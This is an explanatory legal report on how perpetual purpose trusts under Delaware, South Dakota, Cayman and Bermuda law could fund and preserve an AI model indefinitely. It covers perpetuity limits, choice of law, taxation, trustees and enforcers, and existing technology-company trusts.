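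A trust can own land directly for only 110 years, starting when it acquires the land or becomes irrevocable, whichever is later. If a trust becomes irrevocable in 2030 and the trustee buys a small data centre in 2045, the trustee can keep the building until 2155. The building must then go to whoever the trust's terms name to receive property when the trust ends. If the terms name nobody, it goes to the people who receive the trust's income. A pure purpose trust has no such people, so the building would pass to the settlor's relatives as though she had died in 2155 without a will. The relatives could then stop the trustee from running the model there, even though the rest of the trust would continue.

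Under section 503(e), an interest in a company does not count as land, even if land is all the company owns. *Dynasty Trusts* (Gordon and Hayward, 2019), a guide by two Delaware lawyers, confirms that the 110-year limit applies to real estate held in the trust's own name and not to real estate it holds through a company. To avoid the limit, the trustee should therefore form a limited liability company, let the company buy the data centre, and hold the company's shares or membership interests. If that company later ceases to exist and the trustee ends up with the land, the statute allows the trustee to transfer it to a new company.

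The 110-year rule would not matter to most trustees, because they would rent computers or keep their own in somebody else's data centre rather than own a building. A long lease of a whole building might count as an interest in land, though, so it would be sensible to take the lease through a company too.

### Cayman and Bermuda

A STAR trust has no perpetuity period, so it can last indefinitely or for a period the settlor chooses (Collas Crill, *Guide to Cayman Islands STAR trusts*, 2025). STAR trusts have been available since 1997 and can be for persons, purposes or both, so the example could be written as a single STAR trust.

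Other Cayman trusts had a time limit until recently, which was 150 years for discretionary trusts, according to Harneys' *Into Perpetuity* (2026). Since 22 August 2024, a new trust's terms can expressly exclude the rule against perpetuities if the trust holds no Cayman land. As in Delaware, the trust may own an interest in a company that owns land for the company's own business. The trustee of an older trust can apply to the Grand Court to lift the limit. In March 2026, Harneys obtained what it understands to be the first such order, for a family trust.

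The 2024 reform adds little for someone who only wants to run a model. It removes a time limit but not the need for a beneficiary, so a trust solely to run a model still has to be a STAR trust. The reform could help a family that wants an ordinary trust to hold a model for its descendants to use.

Purpose trusts in Bermuda can already last indefinitely. Under a 2009 Act similar to the one Cayman has now adopted, Bermuda's courts can also lift the limit on older family trusts with a fixed term. Harneys reports that the judges refuse to act as a "rubber stamp". They want to see that an extension helps the trust run efficiently and does not materially harm any beneficiary. A settlor who makes a new purpose trust perpetual from the outset does not need to apply to the court.

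### Long vesting periods that do not help

Some states allow terms so long that they seem perpetual in practice. When Dukeminier and Krier were writing, Florida gave interests in a trust 360 years to vest. Adam Hirsch, a law professor in Florida, told them a story that legislators had multiplied the model law's 90 years by four. He could not vouch for the story but was certain that 360 was arbitrary. Florida has since raised its limit to 1,000 years, and Wyoming also chose 1,000, with an exception for land.

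These figures are limits on how long a future owner's interest may take to vest, and they do not necessarily extend the life of a purpose trust. Arizona allows 500 years for vesting, but under its statute on purpose trusts, nobody can enforce a purpose trust for more than 90 years after its creation. Arkansas allows 365 years for vesting but limits purpose trusts to 21 years. Pennsylvania's version of section 409 also has the 21-year limit.

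| Place | Time allowed for interests to vest | Time allowed for a purpose trust |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 365 years | 21 years |
| Arizona | 500 years | 90 years |
| Delaware | No limit, apart from the 110-year land rule | No limit, apart from the 110-year land rule |
| South Dakota | No limit | No limit |
| Cayman (STAR trust) | No limit | No limit |

In Arizona, then, the gift to X's oldest grandchild could wait until 2530, but the trust meant to run the model until then would become unenforceable in 2120. A settlor who asked only about "perpetuities" would miss the earlier limit. Before choosing Florida or any other state with a long vesting period, she should check the limit in its purpose trust statute.

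### States whose constitutions ban perpetuities

A legislature can repeal a common-law rule, but it cannot override its own state's constitution. In *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, Horowitz and Sitkoff (2014) counted nine state constitutions that prohibit "perpetuities", including five in states whose legislatures have passed statutes to allow perpetual trusts. They argue that the drafters meant to ban entails, a medieval arrangement that kept land passing down one family line forever. A perpetual family trust does this with shares instead of land, so they consider it unconstitutional in those states. They reach the same conclusion about recognising a perpetual trust set up elsewhere, which is relevant to whether a court in another state will honour the settlor's choice of law.

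The Arizona Attorney General similarly advised in 2018 that the state's 500-year period was probably invalid. Arizona's constitution forbids any law "permitting any perpetuity or entailment", and the Attorney General reasoned that nobody could have understood those words to allow such a long period when they were drafted. The earlier 90-year period was acceptable because it roughly matched what the common law already permitted. This was advice and not a court judgment, and the 500-year period still appears in the 2026 text of the Arizona Statutes' *Nonvested property interest; general power of appointment; validity; exception*.

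North Carolina's Court of Appeals reached the opposite conclusion in *Brown Brothers Harriman Trust Co. v Benson* (2010). It held that the state's constitution prohibited only unreasonable restraints on selling property, and it upheld the perpetual trust statute. Raatz (2017) supports that reading. After a long study of what "perpetuities" meant when states wrote their constitutions, Raatz concludes that the drafters were worried about property nobody could sell, not about interests that vested too late.

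The two readings affect a trust without heirs in almost the opposite way from a family fortune. The comparison with an entail is weak, because no family line inherits anything while the model runs. If the settlor also leaves the remainder to a named friend, no interest vests late. But if the constitution is aimed at property that nobody can sell, a trust that must keep one particular thing forever is easier to challenge than a family trust whose trustee trades shares every week. The power to sell copies would also help defend the trust here.

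Neither Delaware nor South Dakota has a constitutional ban of this kind. The risk is greatest for someone in one of the nine states who uses local law for convenience. Dukeminier and Krier report that Nevada's voters declined to remove their state's ban in November 2002.

### Should anyone be able to tie up property forever?

Dukeminier and Krier suspect that legislatures abolished the rule against perpetuities without giving much thought to whether it was a good rule. Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin had permitted perpetual trusts for years, but people rarely created them. In 1986, Congress imposed a tax on property that passes down through successive generations, with an exemption of $1 million per person. Money placed in a trust under the exemption could escape the tax for as long as the trust lasted, so wealthy families wanted trusts that never ended. States competed for their business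 by abolishing the rule, and Sitkoff and a colleague estimated that about $100 billion in trust assets had moved to those states by 2003.

This history doesn't show that the old rule was right. Dukeminier and Krier acknowledge that it may already have been outmoded, and that the tax merely gave somebody a reason to get rid of it. The freedom of purpose trusts from time limits was also at least partly deliberate, since the Delaware and South Dakota statutes both name the duration rule. A trust for a model has no successive generations of owners, so the tax motive is largely absent.

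They raise three kinds of objection to perpetual trusts. One is that the property becomes impossible to sell, which they dismiss for any well-drafted family trust. The objection is stronger against a trust that holds the only copy of a model.

Another argument for the old rule is that, without it, the first generation monopolises decisions about wealth. Lewis Simes, a law professor who defended the rule, argued that people should be free to dispose of their property, and that later generations should have this freedom too. They lose it if the dead have already decided where everything goes. Dukeminier and Krier cite a reply by Thomas Gallanis, who observed that many descendants might prefer a trust to outright ownership because it can protect them from creditors, a divorce or their own bad judgment.

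Gallanis's reply that a trust gives descendants the money in a safer form doesn't help a settlor who leaves her money to run a model, because her descendants get none of it. Simes's argument therefore applies more strongly to her trust than to the family trusts he had in mind, although the sums are likely to be much smaller. There is little basis for the old fear that such a fund will come to dominate the economy. As Sitkoff points out, a trust can gain a disproportionate share of a country's wealth only if it outperforms everyone else's investments after paying its trustees. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 to each of two charitable trusts, for Boston and Philadelphia, to grow for most of two centuries. By 1990 the Boston fund had produced less than $5 million and the Philadelphia fund less than half of that.

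The remaining objection is to duration itself, and Dukeminier and Krier give it the most attention. Circumstances change, trustees may prove unsatisfactory, and the beneficiaries of a family trust multiply into the hundreds. A trust for a model has no beneficiaries, so it avoids the last problem. Changing circumstances are a greater risk to it than to a family trust, because descendants can always use money, whereas a particular set of files may become obsolete, illegal or impossible to run. Bad trustees are also a greater risk, because there are no beneficiaries to notice that something has gone wrong.

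In the best-known defence, *A Defense of Perpetual Trusts* (ACTEC Law Journal, 2022), Fein argues that critics have looked only at family trusts designed to avoid tax and overlooked perpetual trusts that benefit society. Legislatures had to grant separate special exemptions for private foundations and for stewardship trusts, which hold a business for a lasting purpose. Now that anyone can create a perpetual trust, Fein expects useful new kinds to appear.

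A trust for an AI model is a new kind of trust, but whether it is useful in Fein's sense depends on who can use the model. If researchers or the public have access, the defence fits well. If the trust only keeps a private companion running for nobody in particular, the defence rests on the claim that people should be free to experiment with their own money, which is a respectable but much weaker argument. On balance, the objections justify giving someone the power to change the terms, but not banning these trusts while the sums are modest and the files are copies.

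### Permission to continue is not a guarantee

If a statute abolishes the time limit, a court will not end the trust merely because of its age. The trust can still end if the money runs out, the last copy of the files is corrupted, or no company will act as trustee. Cronan, in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (2023), thinks perpetual trusts will inevitably need modification as they age, and wants courts and legislatures to make this easier. If they do, a judge in 2150 may have much more freedom to rewrite a settlor's terms than a judge has today.

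A legislature could also bring the limits back. It might exempt existing trusts, since Parliament's Act of 1800 did not apply to Thellusson's own will and Congress exempted trusts created before its 1986 tax, but a later legislature could choose differently. A fallback clause would therefore be prudent. It would provide that if any time limit turns out to apply, the trust continues for the longest period allowed and the remainder then goes to a named recipient. Such a clause costs nothing and would keep the trust running for roughly its first ninety years.

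No clause can protect the fund from poor management. Thellusson's trust survived a challenge in the House of Lords and ran for its full term of nearly 59 years. Simmons attributes the modest sum left at the end to the trustees' mistakes and the cost of litigation.

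## Choosing between Delaware, South Dakota, Cayman and Bermuda law

A settlor can use the trust law of a place where she has never lived. She states in the governing instrument that the law of South Dakota, for example, applies, and she appoints a trustee there. Delaware, South Dakota, the Cayman Islands and Bermuda all let a purpose trust last indefinitely, so her choice depends on other differences between them.

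| | Delaware | South Dakota | Cayman (STAR trust) | Bermuda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the trust valid | A declared purpose that is possible to achieve | A lawful purpose | A written declaration that the STAR rules apply, and a purpose that is lawful and not contrary to public policy | A purpose that is lawful, not contrary to public policy, and certain enough to carry out |
| Trustee | In practice, a Delaware trust company | In practice, a South Dakota resident or trust company | At least one licensed Cayman trust company or registered private trust company | Trust companies that serve the public need a licence |
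| Registration and privacy | No public register | No public register; confidential registration with a court is available | No public register; trustee keeps records at its Cayman office | No public register |
| Local income tax | Possible | None | None | None, though some stamp duty |
| Court decisions | Few | Few | Few, and no reported case refusing to recognise a STAR trust | *Wong*, under appeal |

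### Creating a valid trust

South Dakota law is the most forgiving about wording. Its statute requires courts to interpret a purpose trust in favour of its validity and to presume that the settlor was not merely expressing a wish. Suppose a settlor wrote, "I leave this money to my trustee, who I hope will keep the model running." A court elsewhere might treat this as a request, but a South Dakota court would start by presuming that she meant to impose a duty. If necessary, it could read her letters and emails to find out what she intended.

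Delaware's 2025 amendments clarified that a person does not become a beneficiary merely by receiving payments that further the trust's purpose, according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025). Without that rule, a programmer whom the trustee pays to maintain the model might claim a beneficiary's right to demand an accounting or interfere with the trust. The law firm lists car collections, manuscripts and cryogenically preserved people among the popular subjects of Delaware purpose trusts, so a trust for software would not look especially strange there.

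A STAR trust needs a written document declaring that the STAR rules apply. Without that declaration, the settlor has only an ordinary Cayman trust, which needs a beneficiary. Mourant's *Cayman Islands*, a law firm's guide to STAR trusts, explains that the purpose need not be certain, because the terms can let the trustee or someone else settle any doubt, and otherwise the court can. A trust to "preserve the spirit of our conversations" might therefore be valid in Cayman, though it would probably be too uncertain for Bermuda.

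In *STAR trusts*, written soon after Cayman passed the law in 1997, Hayton doubts that merely holding shares in a company is a purpose, because holding them is a means to some end, which the settlor should specify. The same objection could apply to a trust "to hold the weights of the Model". Hayton sees no problem where the trustee must spend the income on achieving something, so a duty to preserve the model and let people use it should be safe.

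### Finding a trustee

At least one trustee of a STAR trust must be a trust corporation, meaning either a company with a Cayman trust licence or a registered private trust company. According to Carey Olsen's *A guide to Cayman Islands STAR Trusts*, an individual can serve alongside it, and the court can authorise an exception. So a settlor could appoint a friend who understands the model as co-trustee. The trust corporation must also take steps to make sure the settlor understands who can enforce the trust, and it commits an offence if it does not.

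In Delaware and South Dakota, the main reason to appoint a local trustee is to get courts to uphold the choice of law. Goosmann Law's *The South Dakota Advantage* advises people from other states to name a trustee who lives or has an office in South Dakota and to have the assets administered there. The South Dakota Legislature has tried to settle the question in *Chapter 55-3*, which includes a section on when a clause choosing the state's law is "valid, effective, and conclusive", but courts in other states do not have to agree.

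The local trustee does not have to make the important decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a Delaware purpose trust, has five voting trustees and a separate administrative trustee, which is a Delaware institution. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the institution has only narrow powers, which exist to ensure that Delaware has jurisdiction and its law applies. A settlor could similarly pay a Delaware company to hold the money and leave technical decisions to someone who knows how to run a model.

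Bermuda regulates professional trustees. Appleby notes that every trust company serving the public needs an unlimited licence, and that the Bermuda Monetary Authority checks its owners, net assets, insurance and records. These checks reduce the risk that a trustee will steal the fund or collapse, but they do not test whether the trustee can run a server.

### Secrecy and tax

All four places let a settlor keep the trust off a public register. But if she creates it in her will, the terms usually become public when a court admits the will to probate, so a trust made during her lifetime is more private.

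Secrecy is less useful to her than it would be to a rich family, and it could do harm, because if nobody outside the trust company knows about the model, nobody will notice when it stops running. South Dakota deserves particular care. Legal News' *Practicing with a purpose (trust)* (2018), an article by two Boston trust lawyers, criticises the state for not requiring the trustee to file reports, produce regular accounts or even keep the funds separate, unless the terms or a court say otherwise. The lawyers expected the legislature to improve the statute, but the headings in South Dakota Legislature's *Classification and Creation of Trusts* still list all of these as "not required". The settlor should therefore write the duties into her terms, for example by requiring annual accounts, a separate bank account, and a report on whether the stored copies passed their checks.

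Cayman law sets stricter record-keeping rules. The trustee must keep at its Cayman office the trust's terms, the names of the trustee and enforcers, details of everything the settlor contributed, a yearly list of the trust's property, and a record of all spending. These records are private, but they would help a new trustee who took over decades later.

South Dakota has an advantage over Delaware because it has no income tax. Delaware generally taxes a trust that has a Delaware trustee, but lets it deduct income it is saving for beneficiaries who live in other states. Family trusts use this deduction to avoid the tax. A trust for a model has no beneficiaries, so it may not qualify. Morris Nichols warns that the new rule on who counts as a beneficiary may have consequences for state income tax, in Delaware and elsewhere. At 2025 rates, Delaware would charge about $5,600 on taxable income of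 $100,000. Federal income tax applies in both states.

Cayman has no income tax, and Appleby says Bermuda does not tax a trust's income or capital gains. Bermuda charges a nominal stamp duty on some trust documents, with many exemptions, and treats Bermudian settlors and Bermuda-dollar assets differently. An American settlor is unlikely to save much by going offshore, because the United States still taxes its citizens and has strict reporting rules for foreign trusts. The penalty for failing to report a transfer to one can be 35% of the amount transferred.

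### How far the courts have tested these laws

No court in any of the four places has published a decision about a trust to run software. Bermuda at least has a long judgment, *Wong*, on what makes a purpose certain enough, but it could be overturned on appeal. Appleby reported in April 2026 that the Court of Appeal had heard the case in January 2025 and still not given judgment. One issue in the appeal is whether a Bermuda trust can combine charitable and non-charitable purposes. A settlor who wants a single trust for her own model and a public archive would be safer in Cayman, where the statute expressly allows the combination.

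Carey Olsen reports that lawyers at first doubted whether other countries would recognise STAR trusts, but that no court seems to have refused to do so in a reported case. This is only mildly reassuring, because most disputes settle privately and many STAR trusts hold shares in commercial structures where no disappointed heir has a reason to sue.

The Delaware and South Dakota statutes are short, and there are few reported cases on either, so a settlor in either state would rely mainly on the text. Delaware arguably has more experience, because its Court of Chancery regularly hears trust disputes and large technology companies have used its purpose trust statute.

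### Jersey, Guernsey, the British Virgin Islands and the Isle of Man

Appleby lists Jersey, Guernsey, the British Virgin Islands and the Isle of Man among the other places with statutes that validate purpose trusts. Jersey and Guernsey do not require a local trustee, though a Jersey purpose trust cannot directly own land in Jersey. The British Virgin Islands requires at least one trustee with a licence or a recognised professional qualification, and the Isle of Man requires two trustees, one of them similarly qualified. The British Virgin Islands also offers the VISTA trust, which holds shares in a local company and leaves its directors to run the business. This might suit a settlor who wants a company to operate the model without interference from the trustee.

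### Would a court elsewhere honour the choice?

An heir who wants the money will look for a court that dislikes purpose trusts. American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, another summary by the American Law Institute. Section 270 lets the settlor choose the law for a trust of movable property created during her lifetime, provided the chosen state has a substantial relation to the trust, for example because the trustee is there. Applying that state's law must also not violate a strong public policy of the state with which the trust has its most significant relationship.

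In *In re Huber* (2013), a federal bankruptcy court disregarded a trust's choice of law. Donald Huber, a property developer in Washington State, had set up the trust to protect his assets from creditors. Its terms specified Alaskan law and one of its trustees was an Alaskan trust company, but its only asset in Alaska was a $10,000 certificate of deposit. The court applied Washington law because it found that the trust's most significant relationship was with Washington, which had a strong policy against people using trusts to hide their own property from creditors.

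A trust for an AI model should fare better because it does not deprive creditors of money they are owed. An heir would have to show that the local limit on purpose trusts expresses a strong policy, not just that local law is different, since a choice-of-law clause would be pointless if it worked only where the two laws were the same. A 21-year limit that legislators copied from a model code is weak evidence of such a policy, but a ban on perpetuities in the state's constitution is much stronger evidence.

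Outside the United States, the main treaty is the Hague Trusts Convention of 1985. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so it matters mostly when the dispute reaches a court in a country that has joined, such as the United Kingdom, Italy or Switzerland. Article 2 defines a trust as property under a trustee's control "for the benefit of a beneficiary or for a specified purpose". The last phrase covers purpose trusts, and Carey Olsen cites this definition to argue that member countries should generally recognise a STAR trust.

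Article 18 of the convention also lets a court refuse to apply a foreign trust law that is manifestly incompatible with its own public policy. Hayton thinks an English court would refuse if an English settlor put English property into a STAR purpose trust, either directly or by first transferring it to a Cayman company. He sees no problem if she starts with $10 million in a Cayman bank account and the trustees later use it to buy English assets through a Cayman company. The distinction seems rather artificial, because the settlor, the purpose and the final assets could be the same in both cases, but an English settlor can easily follow it by moving cash to Cayman before she creates the trust and letting the trustees buy what they need.

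The trustee's location usually matters most, because a court there can order the trustee to pay or stop paying. The settlor's home matters for her will and for any claims by her spouse and children. The servers' location matters least, because the trustee can copy the files to another country in an afternoon.

### A New York settlor, a South Dakota trustee and servers in Virginia

Suppose a woman in New York puts $2 million and an open-weight model into a trust with a South Dakota trust company as trustee. She chooses South Dakota law in the trust's terms, and the trustee rents servers in Virginia. After her death, her son asks a New York court to declare the trust void.

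The result may depend on whether she created the trust in her will. New York has a statute for pet trusts but none for purpose trusts in general. Under its estates law, the law of the testator's home determines whether a will's gift of personal property is valid. The son could therefore argue that New York law governs the gift and that the trust fails under it. The trustee could cite *Chamberlain v Chamberlain* (1871), in which New York's highest court upheld a New Yorker's gift to a Pennsylvania charity and saw no reason for New York to prevent perpetuities in other states. But that gift was charitable, so the trustee could not be sure of winning.

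The trustee has a much stronger case for applying South Dakota law if the settlor created and funded the trust while alive. In *Hutchison v Ross* (1933), New York's highest court considered a trust that a man living in Quebec had made for his wife. Quebec law would have made the trust void, but the court applied New York law and upheld it because the property was in New York and the parties had meant the trust to be administered there. By the same reasoning, South Dakota law should govern money that a South Dakota company holds and administers. A settlor is therefore safer transferring most of the fund during her lifetime than starting with $100 and leaving the rest by will.

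The son might also have trouble getting the trustee into a New York court. In *Hanson v Denckla* (1958), a woman had created a trust with a Delaware trustee and later moved to Florida. After her death, the Florida courts held the trust invalid. The United States Supreme Court ruled that Florida had no jurisdiction over the trustee, which had no office and did no business in Florida, and that Delaware did not have to honour the Florida judgment. A South Dakota company with no New York business could make the same argument, but a company with a branch in Manhattan would find it harder.

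Virginia has adopted the Uniform Trust Code, including its 21-year limit on purpose trusts. But Virginia's version also upholds the settlor's choice of law unless that choice conflicts with a strong public policy of the place with the most significant relationship to the issue. A rented server is a slight connection, so Virginia's limit should not apply. Virginia law would still govern practical matters at the data centre. The police could seize the disks under a warrant, and the host may be able to cut off access if the trustee does not pay its bill, regardless of the trust's terms. If the trustee owned the servers, the local government could also tax them. These are good reasons to rent and to keep a full copy of the files in another state.

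Her choice of law does not protect the trust from a surviving spouse or New York's tax authorities. A surviving spouse in New York can claim up to a third of the estate, and some lifetime transfers count towards it, including gifts made in the last year before death. The tax authorities would treat the trust as a New York resident because she lived there when she created it, but it would owe no New York income tax as long as all its trustees, property and sources of income were outside the state. Appointing her best friend in Brooklyn as co-trustee could therefore make the trust taxable.

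On these facts, a lifetime trust would probably survive. It would be much more likely to fail if the South Dakota company were trustee in name only, while the money stayed in a New York bank and the friend in Brooklyn made every decision, because the trust would then look too much like Huber's.

### Purpose trusts that technology companies already use

Facebook used a Delaware purpose trust to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's decisions about what people may post. *Independence With a Purpose*, by Thomas, Duda and Maurer, describes an irrevocable trust that owns a limited liability company (LLC). The LLC signs contracts with the board's members, hires staff and rents offices. When it needs money, its managers direct the corporate trustee to pay it from the trust fund. Under the trust's terms, the fund starts in conservative investments, which the trustee can change only with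 Facebook's consent.

A trust could come quite close to what is needed to keep a model running if the trustee owned a company that rented servers and employed engineers, while a separate person with technical knowledge decided what to spend. The company would sign the hosting contracts, so replacing the trustee would not affect them.

The comparison fails on funding. Facebook put in $130 million at the start, and in 2022 the company, by then called Meta, added another $150 million. The trust could start with less than it would need to run forever because its settlor was a very rich company that could add more. A woman who dies in 2030 cannot add money in 2050, so she has to provide enough by the time she dies.

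Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust uses the same Delaware statute, but its main property is a share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 before the company's public listing, states that the trust's Class T stock elects a majority of the directors and has no economic rights. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trust holds a single Class T share with no expiry date. When Anthropic designed the trust in 2023, it planned for the trust to eventually elect three of five directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of seven directors after the November 2026 listing, and a general vote in which the founders hold 50.1% fills the other three seats.

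Anthropic's trust shares the company's purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. That purpose does not oblige anyone to keep a particular model running. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees could choose directors who care about preserving old models, but they could not order an engineer to switch one back on.

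Under the 2023 design of Anthropic's trust, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The details are hard to check from outside because the trust agreement was not public in early October 2026, as loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

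These two examples show that Delaware purpose trusts can work for serious technology companies, but they are much weaker evidence that such a trust can pay a computing bill forever. A trust can hold a voting share for centuries at almost no cost, and Anthropic's trustees can call on the company's own information and resources to do their work. If they do nothing for a year, they can still vote the share the next year. If a trustee stops paying for inference for a year, the model stops running, and if the trustee was also paying someone to store the only copy, the model may be lost. However, the share is worthless once the company is gone, whereas a well-funded trust with its own model files could outlast the company that made them.

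### Which law suits which settlor

For most Americans with an open-weight model and a modest fund, South Dakota is the best choice. It has no income tax, and its law expressly allows trusts for the care of property and provides for generous interpretation of a clumsy document. The settlor should create the trust during her lifetime, put most of the money in at once, and require the trustee to provide the accounts that the statute does not require.

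Delaware is better for complicated arrangements, such as when a company that builds models wants several groups to share control of a trust that preserves them. Delaware lawyers have done this kind of work before, and the company can afford advice on whether Delaware will tax the income.

A STAR trust best suits someone outside the United States, especially if her money is already in Cayman or she wants one trust to provide for a private model, a public archive and some family members. She has to pay for a licensed trustee and should be comfortable with law that few reported cases have tested. Bermuda law allows much of the same, but while the *Wong* appeal is undecided she has little reason to prefer it unless she already has a trustee there.

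## Appointing the enforcer

Whichever of these laws the settlor chooses, somebody has to be able to take the trustee to court after she dies. Trustees commonly charge a yearly percentage of the fund, so a trustee that stops paying for inference keeps the fund larger and earns a larger fee. If running the model costs $60,000 a year and the trustee charges 1%, ten years of leaving it switched off would add $600,000 to the fund, before any growth, and $6,000 to the annual fee. Few trustees would do this deliberately. More likely, a server will break and nobody at the trust company will notice, because nobody there uses the model.

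With no beneficiary to complain, a purpose trust depends on its enforcer, and the four places define the job differently.

| | South Dakota | Delaware | Cayman (STAR trust) | Bermuda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an enforcer required? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Who can sue the trustee? | The enforcer | The enforcer or the settlor, though the terms can give one person the exclusive right | Only an enforcer | An enforcer, the settlor, a trustee or anyone with a sufficient interest; otherwise the Attorney General |
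| Can the trustee be the enforcer? | No | No express ban | No express ban | No |
| What if there is no enforcer? | The court must appoint one | The court can appoint one | The trustee must apply to the court within 30 days | Others can still sue |

### Appointment and the right to information

The settlor normally names the enforcer in the governing instrument. If no enforcer is acting, a South Dakota court must appoint one. Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Enforcement of purpose of trust by enforcer*, no purpose trust can fail for lack of an enforcer. The enforcer is a fiduciary, meaning someone who must put the job ahead of their own interests, and cannot also be the trustee or the adviser who controls the trust's payments. The enforcer can demand reasonable information from the trustee, including periodic accounts. This only partly makes up for the state not requiring accounts, because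 the enforcer has to ask for them.

Delaware leaves more to the settlor. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which amended the state's law in 2025, makes an enforcer a fiduciary unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. A friend might be more willing to serve without that duty, but could then ignore the trust for years with little risk, so the settlor should keep the default. Anyone who accepts the job also submits to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts. Morris Nichols notes that the state's rules on trustees' liability, including those on damages and legal fees, now cover enforcers.

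The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 89* allows a settlor to appoint people "whether or not born," so she could name her sister's oldest living descendant as enforcer. The job would then pass down the family without new appointments.

Under the Cayman Islands' *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)*, an enforcer has the same rights to information as a beneficiary of an ordinary trust, including the right to inspect and copy trust documents. The settlor can give the enforcer either a right or a duty to enforce the trust. A duty is much safer, because an enforcer with only a right to sue may be free to do nothing.

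Only an enforcer can sue to enforce a STAR trust. In *In the Matter of the G Trust* (2024), a trustee asked the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands to declare what a deed meant and, if necessary, correct it. Justice Kawaley, who had also decided *Wong* in Bermuda, at first assumed that certain beneficiaries should argue the other side at the trust's expense. Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024) explains that he dropped this assumption because the statute makes enforcement the enforcer's job, not the beneficiaries'. He left the judge who would hear the main case to decide whether anyone needed to oppose the trustee.

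People whom a settlor allows to use her model would therefore have no right to sue if the service stopped, even if the trust's terms named them. They would have to persuade the enforcer to act. If the settlor wants her daughter to be able to sue, she would need to appoint her daughter as an enforcer.

Bermuda removed the requirement to appoint an enforcer in 2009, according to Appleby. The settlor can still appoint one or, according to Carey Olsen, serve as enforcer herself. Anyone with a sufficient interest can apply to the court, so a regular user of the model might be able to sue even if the enforcer had died and nobody had noticed.

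Wide access to the court can also help people who want the trust to fail. In a 2014 Bermuda case, a man sued the trustees of four purpose trusts on behalf of his late father's estate, claiming that his father had not properly consented to putting the assets into trust. He asked to see documents the trustees had mentioned in a related application. The judge held that the son stood in his father's place as settlor and had a sufficient interest in enforcing the trusts, so the trustees could not withhold their legal advice from him. Appleby objected that the son was attacking the trusts, and that the statute lets the settlor enforce a trust but does not mention the settlor's estate. The objection seems right. If other judges follow the ruling, an heir who wants the fund may be able to read the trustee's legal advice on defending it.

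### Asking the court for approval

An enforcer may have to make decisions as well as watch the trustee. Under the sample clause, for example, the enforcer decides whether a compressed copy still counts as the Model. If the enforcer gets this wrong, someone may claim that the enforcer allowed the trustee to replace the model.

An enforcer in the Cayman Islands can ask the Grand Court to approve a decision before acting on it. *AA v JTC (Cayman) Limited* (2024) concerned a purpose trust whose enforcer could tell the trustee how to use the rights attached to certain shares. The enforcer applied in January 2024, and Justice Kawaley approved the decision on 12 February. According to an article on the legal site JD Supra, this was the first published judgment on such an application by an enforcer. The court asks whether the enforcer has the power to make the decision, genuinely believes it furthers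 the trust's purpose, has reached a conclusion open to a reasonable enforcer, and has no conflict of interest that should prevent approval.

The court would ask only whether a reasonable enforcer could accept the compressed copy after seeing the test results, even if the judge would have preferred to pay for the full version. The law firm Campbells warns that an enforcer who does not disclose all the relevant facts loses the protection of the court's approval.

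The Cayman Islands statute also lets the enforcer of a purpose trust ask the court to cancel a decision that the trustee made by mistake. Suppose an engineer wrongly reports that no modern chip can run the model, so the trustee ends the hosting contract. The enforcer would have to show that the trustee overlooked something relevant, or relied on something irrelevant, and would otherwise have decided differently. The enforcer would not have to prove that the trustee did anything wrong. However, the court cannot take property back from a buyer who paid for it in good faith without knowing about the problem, and a court order cannot recover deleted files.

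### Pay, removal and replacement

In South Dakota an enforcer is entitled to reasonable pay unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, so the settlor has to budget for it. She should set the fee or a formula for it in the terms, because if the trustee decides the enforcer's pay each year, the enforcer has a reason to keep the trustee happy.

The terms should also explain how to remove an enforcer. South Dakota's section on enforcers has no procedure for this. In Delaware, anyone whose interest in the purpose goes beyond that of the general public can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an enforcer. Someone who uses the model every week would have a good argument that they have such an interest, but a stranger who likes old software probably would not. The terms can exclude this right, but the settlor should leave it in place.

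In Cayman, if an enforcer with a duty to act is unable, unwilling or unfit to do so, the trustee or another enforcer can ask the court to appoint a new one. A court may not need proof of misconduct to remove an enforcer. In Guernsey's *Billevese Trust* case, the court held that judges can remove a protector without misconduct but should not do so lightly, according to an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' writing.

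Replacing an enforcer who dies is a bigger problem, because it will happen many times over the life of a perpetual trust. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) describes a rule that Delaware passed in July 2026 for filling trustee and enforcer vacancies. If the trust's terms provide no workable way to fill a position, or the person who should fill it does not do so within 60 days of learning of the vacancy, the beneficiaries can choose someone by unanimous consent.

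This does not help a trust that exists only to run a model, because such a trust has no beneficiaries. The official synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 297* (2026) mentions that representatives can consent for beneficiaries, but here they would have nobody to represent. Somebody would have to go to the Court of Chancery. The new rule also does not require anyone to fill a vacancy unless the trust's terms or another law requires it. The settlor should therefore state that the trust must always have an enforcer, and name an organisation to choose one if the usual method fails.

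If no suitable enforcer remains, Cayman law requires the trustee to apply to the court within 30 days. A trustee who knowingly fails to do so commits an offence and can be fined up to $10,000. The threat of a fine is useful because, once the last enforcer dies, the trustee may be the only person who can apply and may prefer to go unsupervised.

### What the Privy Council's ruling on protectors changes

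A settlor may also appoint a trust protector, who usually has power to approve or block certain decisions, whereas an enforcer's basic job is to make the trustee carry out the purpose. One person can hold both roles, and South Dakota's statute expressly allows it.

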